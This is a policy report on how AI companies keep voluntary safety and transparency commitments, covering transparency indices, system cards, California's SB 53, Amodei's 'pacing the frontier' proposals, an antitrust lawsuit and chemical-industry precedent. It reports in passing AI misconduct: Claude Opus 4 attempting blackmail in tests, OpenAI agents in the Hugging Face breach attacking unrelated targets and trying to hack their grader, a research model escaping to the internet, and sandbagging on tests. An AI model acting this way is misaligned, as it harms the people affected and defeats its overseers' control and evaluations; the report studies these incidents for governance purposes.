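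The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour.

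Companies did best on watermarking and provenance, averaging 92 per cent. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or images had nothing to label and got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

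A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without publishing evidence that it had. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences publicly, since the details could help thieves.

Public reporting is therefore a fairer test, and the average there was 64 per cent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations.

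### A falling transparency score

Two of the same researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on a yearly index of how much developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

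The fall in scores since 2024 is less certain than it looks, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made many of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for an incomplete description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers also scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time.

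Other signs of decline are harder to dismiss. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, although the researchers had asked more companies. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Harder questions alone would not obviously reverse the order. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

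Computing power is one of the biggest gaps in what companies disclose. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much they had used to train their main model. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had recommended piloting such measurements. Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure for the models that probably used the most computing power.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million in total, far less than frontier developers spend, so IBM probably has fewer secrets worth protecting.

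### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their openness. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence.

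Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The top three companies all got their best grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for the other two. Their worst grades were for preparing to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company got above a D+.

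The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. This puts companies that disagree with the institute at a disadvantage, so the grade isn't purely a measure of openness.

A more basic weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also has trouble telling a company that does little safety work from one that doesn't report the work it does.

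### What companies say about the scoring

Companies have mostly responded by disputing individual points or declining to take part. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft score. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Some of the low marks were therefore due to information that the researchers had not found or the companies had not yet written down.

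The information that companies publish is hard to find. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. For an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for an average of eight it missed material they had found. If specialists overlook that much, a busy foreign ministry would probably overlook more.

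Of the companies that declined to prepare a report, one said it was not an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to other businesses. That last argument is weak, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

Other objections led the researchers to change the questions. For instance, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they use, or its contract may forbid it to say. It can now earn the point by naming the supplier that has the information. Anthropic and Google have also cited security to justify withholding some information, but both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point for that question.

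Rankings also depend heavily on the questions assessors ask. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to score how complete companies' documentation was, and gave 45 per cent of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. It put xAI among the leaders, at about 80 per cent, although Wan and colleagues had placed it joint last. The two teams examined different versions of xAI's model, Grok, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

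### Promises that companies broke

The clearest broken promises date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish safety frameworks, each setting out which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Four more joined later. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the companies had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

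By March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-testing non-profit METR, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) again listed eight companies without a proper framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

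Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. The promise to publish one was specific and had a date, so it is hard to dispute that they broke it.

Still, counting broken promises is a poor way to find the most secretive companies. Z.ai has no framework, but it answered the institute's survey, and the institute considers it more open than its Chinese peers. DeepSeek also lacks a framework, but broke no promise because it never signed the Seoul commitments.

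### Promises too vague to test

It is much harder to say whether the companies with frameworks have kept their word. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the Seoul promise. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

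Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their rules. They also scored only what the documents promised, not what the companies did. More worryingly, they found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. If a company promises to consider a pause "as appropriate" and then continues development, nobody outside can show that it broke its promise.

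*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly points out that an auditor's verdict on a vague commitment depends heavily on how the auditor interprets it. One remedy is for the company to turn each commitment into specific internal controls that an auditor can check one by one, as auditors already do in finance.

The White House commitments were also vague. One was to protect children, but it didn't say how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Meta also claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers disagreed, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Both readings are possible, since the commitment didn't specify whether public disclosure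 was enough.

Companies can also change a promise before anyone tests it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

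### System cards, late and on time

Companies released several important models in 2025 without a system card. Publishing one should be the easiest promise to keep, because the developer has already run most of the tests, writes the card itself and chooses the release date.

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released the model in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. Google described the March version as experimental. Experts told TechCrunch that the card was sparse and did not mention Google's own safety framework.
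- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without a card and said that none would follow, because it was not a frontier model.
- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later.
- **Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic published a card of about 120 pages on the day of release in May 2025. It reported that the model had attempted blackmail in tests.

None of the three companies clearly broke a promise by publishing late or not at all. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" model open to the public counts as released. Google had decided that for itself, as OpenAI had decided what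 "frontier" meant.

A card can also be published on time but contain little information. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of the risks when they released the model. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues think companies publish less about risks because such evidence attracts lawsuits, whereas evidence of ability brings in customers.

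Companies still differed widely in 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming but found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, which had no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed description of how they intend their models to behave.

Outsiders can learn just as little from disclosure between companies. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information under their 2025 agreement, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of danger they had reported.

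### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 now makes some of these gaps illegal. Besides incident reports, it requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A company with annual revenue of more than $500 million must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, with the results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.

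SB 53 now defines frontier models by a threshold for computing power, so companies no longer decide which models count. A six-week delay for a model above that threshold would break the law. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

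In the European Union, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must send the AI Office a detailed report before they put one of the most powerful models on the market. Mistral has signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The report includes the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its standing instructions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one would help reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know much more about an American model than Chinese officials do.

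### Could a foreign government believe a card?

A Chinese official who reads an American system card has reason to doubt it. The company may have exaggerated its model's abilities to impress investors, and an American government that wanted to deter a rival might welcome the exaggeration. A high test score may also partly reflect memorized answers, since none of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions.

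The card may also understate a model's dangerous abilities. A tester who gives the model poor tools, or stops after a few attempts, will find fewer of them than a determined attacker would. A model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose. Unless the company explains in detail how hard it tried to draw out these abilities, readers may not be able to tell whether the model is harmless or the testing was weak.

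Legal penalties help a little. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can now be fined for misrepresenting that risk in a card. But the maximum fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and American officials would decide whether to impose it, which would do little to reassure a government that suspects Washington and the company of working together.

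The timing of cards is also a problem, because companies generally write them for models they are about to sell, not for models still in training, like the one that entered the Australian government system. SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal use too, but a framework describes procedures rather than what a particular unreleased model can do.

The law also lets companies remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or US national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. A reader in Beijing might therefore learn that a company had withheld information about cyberattacks, for example, but not whether its model was good at them.

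## Have companies proposed limits on their own development?

None of the measures on the 2023 list would slow a company down, but OpenAI's leaders had already suggested one that would. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever floated a cap on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. They also wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects, to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Ten weeks later OpenAI published the workshop proceedings, which urged caution about the same analogy.

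The suggestion placed no limits on OpenAI at the time, because the authority did not exist and the three executives wanted companies to stay free to build anything below a high capability threshold. More specific requests came in 2026.

### From disclosure to a power to block

Anthropic had mostly asked governments for transparency laws, and it supported California's SB 53. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He saw disclosure as a way to at least get evidence for a better law. He thought that evidence now existed, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks.

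Amodei wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. He also asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

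He had reason to worry about those. That same month, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The government used export controls, which Congress had not written for this purpose.

Amodei's June proposal was about releasing models, so a company could still train whatever it liked. The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about development itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to pace automated AI research. This is more modest than the title suggests, because the signatories wanted only the option to slow down later. They argued that no company or country could realistically slow down alone.

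Amodei signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Signatories this senior make it hard to dismiss as a staff protest, but like the 2023 proceedings, it committed no company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, added a comment that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

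### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities now. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July breach of Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

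He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. He wrote that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

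Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose the benefits.

The November essay is a draft outline for an American law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five principles. Companies would have to assess risks when they began training a frontier model, when they began using one internally, and before they released one. The government or licensed testers would examine models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build a better one. They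 could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The biggest change since June is that the testers could block internal training as well as releases. A regulator with that power could prevent a model from being created, which no measure on the 2023 list would allow.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to keep companies that comply liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These are unusual requests from a large company, since businesses that ask for federal rules often want them to replace stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both requests, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" overall.

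The table separates what Anthropic has done from what it wants others to do.

| Subject | Anthropic's own steps | What it wants from rivals | What it wants from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun to give them access much like an employee's | The same access | A law that requires it |
| AI that helps build better AI | A 14-day wait for each new frontier model | The same wait for everyone, set by law | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
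| Training | At least a six-week delay to its next model | Common limits on the pace of progress | Power to block training when safety has not kept up |
| Release | A pause in the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse | Common safety standards | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release |
| China | None | None | Talks on safety, together with tighter export controls |

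Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end any of them at any time. Anthropic has already weakened an earlier pledge to pause, so a rival government would have good reason to doubt that these steps will last.

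### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety tester with access to a company much like an employee's. Amodei wants evaluators to check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

Customers and testers with ordinary paid access cannot verify the 14-day wait because they cannot see which model Anthropic's researchers use to write code or run experiments. An evaluator inside the company could find the date training ended in internal records and check whether anyone used the model for capabilities research in the following two weeks. The evaluator might also hear about a false police tip or a break-in long before the public did.

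In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders have therefore already learned something important from the arrangement, although the finding also supports Amodei's argument.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop. If the two disagreed, METR could go public or quit, provided its contract allowed it, and Anthropic could find another evaluator.

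This is a serious weakness in the voluntary version. It would matter less under the law Amodei proposes, where a regulator could act on the evaluators' findings. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a recent policy document, also recommends industry-wide steps such as embedded evaluators.

A law would not solve the problem for the Chinese government. METR is an American organisation, and its contracts and US export rules would probably limit what it could tell a foreign government. Chinese officials might still trust METR's statements more than the company's.

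### How much would a 14-day wait slow things down?

A 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would not slow a company much at present. If the company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, the newest model can still help with that research on 76 of them, and the previous model can do the work during the wait. With a 90-day wait, the newest model could not help until its successor was ready.

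The wait would have little effect unless AI began to build its own successors very quickly. A 14-day wait before each model could start on the next would allow at most 26 generations a year, and waits of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. He also imagines that runaway self-improvement might need only six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would give only 84 days to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years.

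Amodei answers that the wait may grow, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. But he recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone and has adopted 14 days for his own company. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. That seems right, and it is also his best argument for a law, because a company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait at all would soon stop being a frontier company.

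Two details could weaken the rule further. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and so have to wait. It also sensibly exempts research on safety and security, but safety is hard to separate from capability. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is a larger sacrifice. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American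 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident prompted the decision.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a week in which the price had fallen below its starting level. Still, a company that delays training for six weeks need not lose six weeks of sales, because it can keep selling and improving its existing models.

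### How would anyone measure pace?

Governments cannot enforce a limit on progress unless they can measure it. Computing power is the obvious measure, because a regulator can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used. Amodei's June proposal relied on a computing-power threshold.

Six months later, his colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a good reason to doubt it. Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated these figures. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it remains useful for judging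 what a company could do next.

That number is also the threshold in SB 53. If California counts operations the way Kaplan does, its law does not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and some of the world's most capable systems fall outside the strictest transparency rules in the United States. Any treaty that copied the threshold would have the same gap.

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), it published a record of how well its models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code. The test works on models that have finished pretraining and nothing else. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of how surprised it was by what actually came next:

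loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22 and the perplexity to 1.25.

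In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's figures to calculate that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Researchers would normally have expected the decline to slow. This is some of the best public evidence for Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, and it relies on a competitor's figures. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI for the measure.

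OpenAI's test would need a lot of work before a government could write it into a rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it, because it uses private code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. A regulator could fix both problems by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character.

The incentives are harder to fix. A company now wants its loss to look low, because investors and customers like progress, but under a speed limit it would want the loss to look high and might give testers a weaker model than its best. An evaluator embedded in the company could catch that, but an inspector who saw only the score could not. The measure also excludes everything a model learns after pretraining, including most of what makes it useful or dangerous as an agent.

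### OpenAI's response and its two pauses

Altman replied to Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and accepted embedded evaluators for OpenAI, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit. Two days after his reply, he said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

By then OpenAI had already paused some of its own work. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. The pause came a month after the Hugging Face breach and was probably a response to it.

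The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause was in force when Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September.

The dates and scope of both pauses come from OpenAI, and a foreign government would have had to take the company's word for them. Satellite images of a data centre or records of its electricity use would show little about whether training had stopped, because a company can keep its computers running to serve customers. OpenAI had accepted embedded evaluators only eight days before the September pause began, so a full team was unlikely to have been in place by then.

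OpenAI's admission that a model had escaped has some credibility, because the failure was embarrassing and inventing it would not have won customers. The announcements are weaker evidence that development has slowed, because a company can pause after an incident without committing to a slower pace.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described what had changed since then. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for ways out of containment so that staff can close them. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

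These rules are much more concrete than the frameworks in which companies promise to "consider" a pause. An evaluator could order a test halt and time how long it takes. But the rules restrict how OpenAI develops models without limiting how capable the models may become. OpenAI also reviews its own safety cases, and its competitors do not have to follow the rules.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

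Amodei wanted companies to coordinate, which raises a legal problem in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the classic example, but an agreement to limit output or quality can also break the law. Section 1 does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic can delay a model for six weeks on its own. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other a six-week delay, they might have a serious legal problem.

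On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The alleged harm, as Levine (2026) describes it in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, is that subscribers pay partly for a steady stream of better models, so they get less for their money if the models improve more slowly and the price stays the same. The plaintiffs want an injunction and damages of three times their loss.

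Plaintiffs in antitrust conspiracy cases usually have to uncover a secret deal. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this complaint has no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Instead, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's remark that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

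Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Lehane made his remark about several weeks of joint work with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

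The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because nobody named a rate of progress, a model or a date. Altman's refusal to wait is less damaging in context. He was talking about giving people confidence in AI safety, and a company can do much of that alone. The complaint concedes that the effect on products has not shown up yet. The weeks of private meetings could be a bigger problem for the companies. If documents showed that they had discussed release dates, the case would look much stronger.

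Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow development. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding was meant to keep buildings safe. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The AI companies would be slowing down for the public's benefit, whereas the carmakers were accused of doing so at the public's expense, but both cases suggest that courts do not like competitors to decide among themselves how fast a technology should improve.

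The plaintiffs object to companies regulating one another, but not to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

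Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes from an antitrust lawyer's point of view that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although customers can still sue if the answer is favourable.

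Whether an antitrust waiver is justified depends on what the companies want to discuss. A waiver is easy to defend if it lets them warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but one that lets the market leaders agree on how fast everyone may improve could protect their lead as well as the public. A law that imposes the same wait on every frontier company would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. An agreement between governments would have the same advantage once each government wrote it into domestic law.

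By 3 October, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026. The court has probably not yet ruled on any of these arguments. Until it does, company lawyers are likely to favour steps that each company takes alone, and competition keeps those steps small.

### Those who have not agreed

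The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia has an interest in a fast race because it sells chips, although that does not make Huang wrong. The US government was also unenthusiastic, and President Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax".

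Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is not among the supporters whom Parekh lists, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* did not sue the company. Yet Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the July petition, as did a vice-president for AI research and the director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". If a company's senior staff want the option of a slower pace but its management does not commit to one, the company will keep its pace. Each rival that slows down then improves Meta's position slightly.

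Critics say something similar about Anthropic. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead keeps its lead if it persuades everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but doubts that anyone should rely on an industry to restrain itself. Anthropic's delay of its own next model partly answers this criticism, since a company that cared only about its lead would have asked others to slow down without doing so itself.

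China has not agreed either, and its agreement matters most to the plan. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on AI safety, and he welcomes the new channel for incidents. He also wants to keep American chip export controls and supports three bills to strengthen restrictions, including one on chip security. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In September he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work. A slowdown that long would use up the American lead unless China slowed down too or the export controls held it back. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return for slowing down, and Amodei's plan rules that out.

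## What did industry do in the talks on chemical and biological weapons?

Amodei wants a law that would put outside inspectors in private companies. Chemical companies faced a similar prospect in the 1980s, when governments were negotiating a treaty that would send foreign inspectors into commercial factories. The companies helped to write the inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1997. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the older ban on biological weapons. Drug and biotechnology companies opposed a central part of that plan, and the talks collapsed in 2001.

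### Why chemical companies wanted a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Compliance is hard to verify from a distance because many of the ingredients are ordinary commercial goods. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard agent. Inspectors would have to enter commercial plants to check compliance.

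American companies had not always supported such treaties. Some made poison gas in the First World War and lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) dates the change to 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began to support a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to shape the treaty rather than live with a bad one, and they knew opposing it would look terrible. In *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, Winzoski (2011) gives most weight to the industry's image, which had suffered from scandals such as the one over Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces used in Vietnam.

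### Advice and rehearsals

The association told senators in May 1992 that company representatives had often travelled to Geneva over the previous five years to advise the American delegation and others. Its letter appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). Will Carpenter, a vice-president at Monsanto's agricultural group, led the association's work on the treaty. After a conference in Australia in 1989, trade associations from North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia set up a joint forum that met regularly in Geneva.

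Companies also let governments rehearse inspections in their plants. By 1993 countries had held more than 200 trial inspections at government and industrial sites. FAS's campaign sheet *Industry, business support CWC* credits American industry with seven "full-fledged" trials, but the Office of Technology Assessment counts two of them as simulations.

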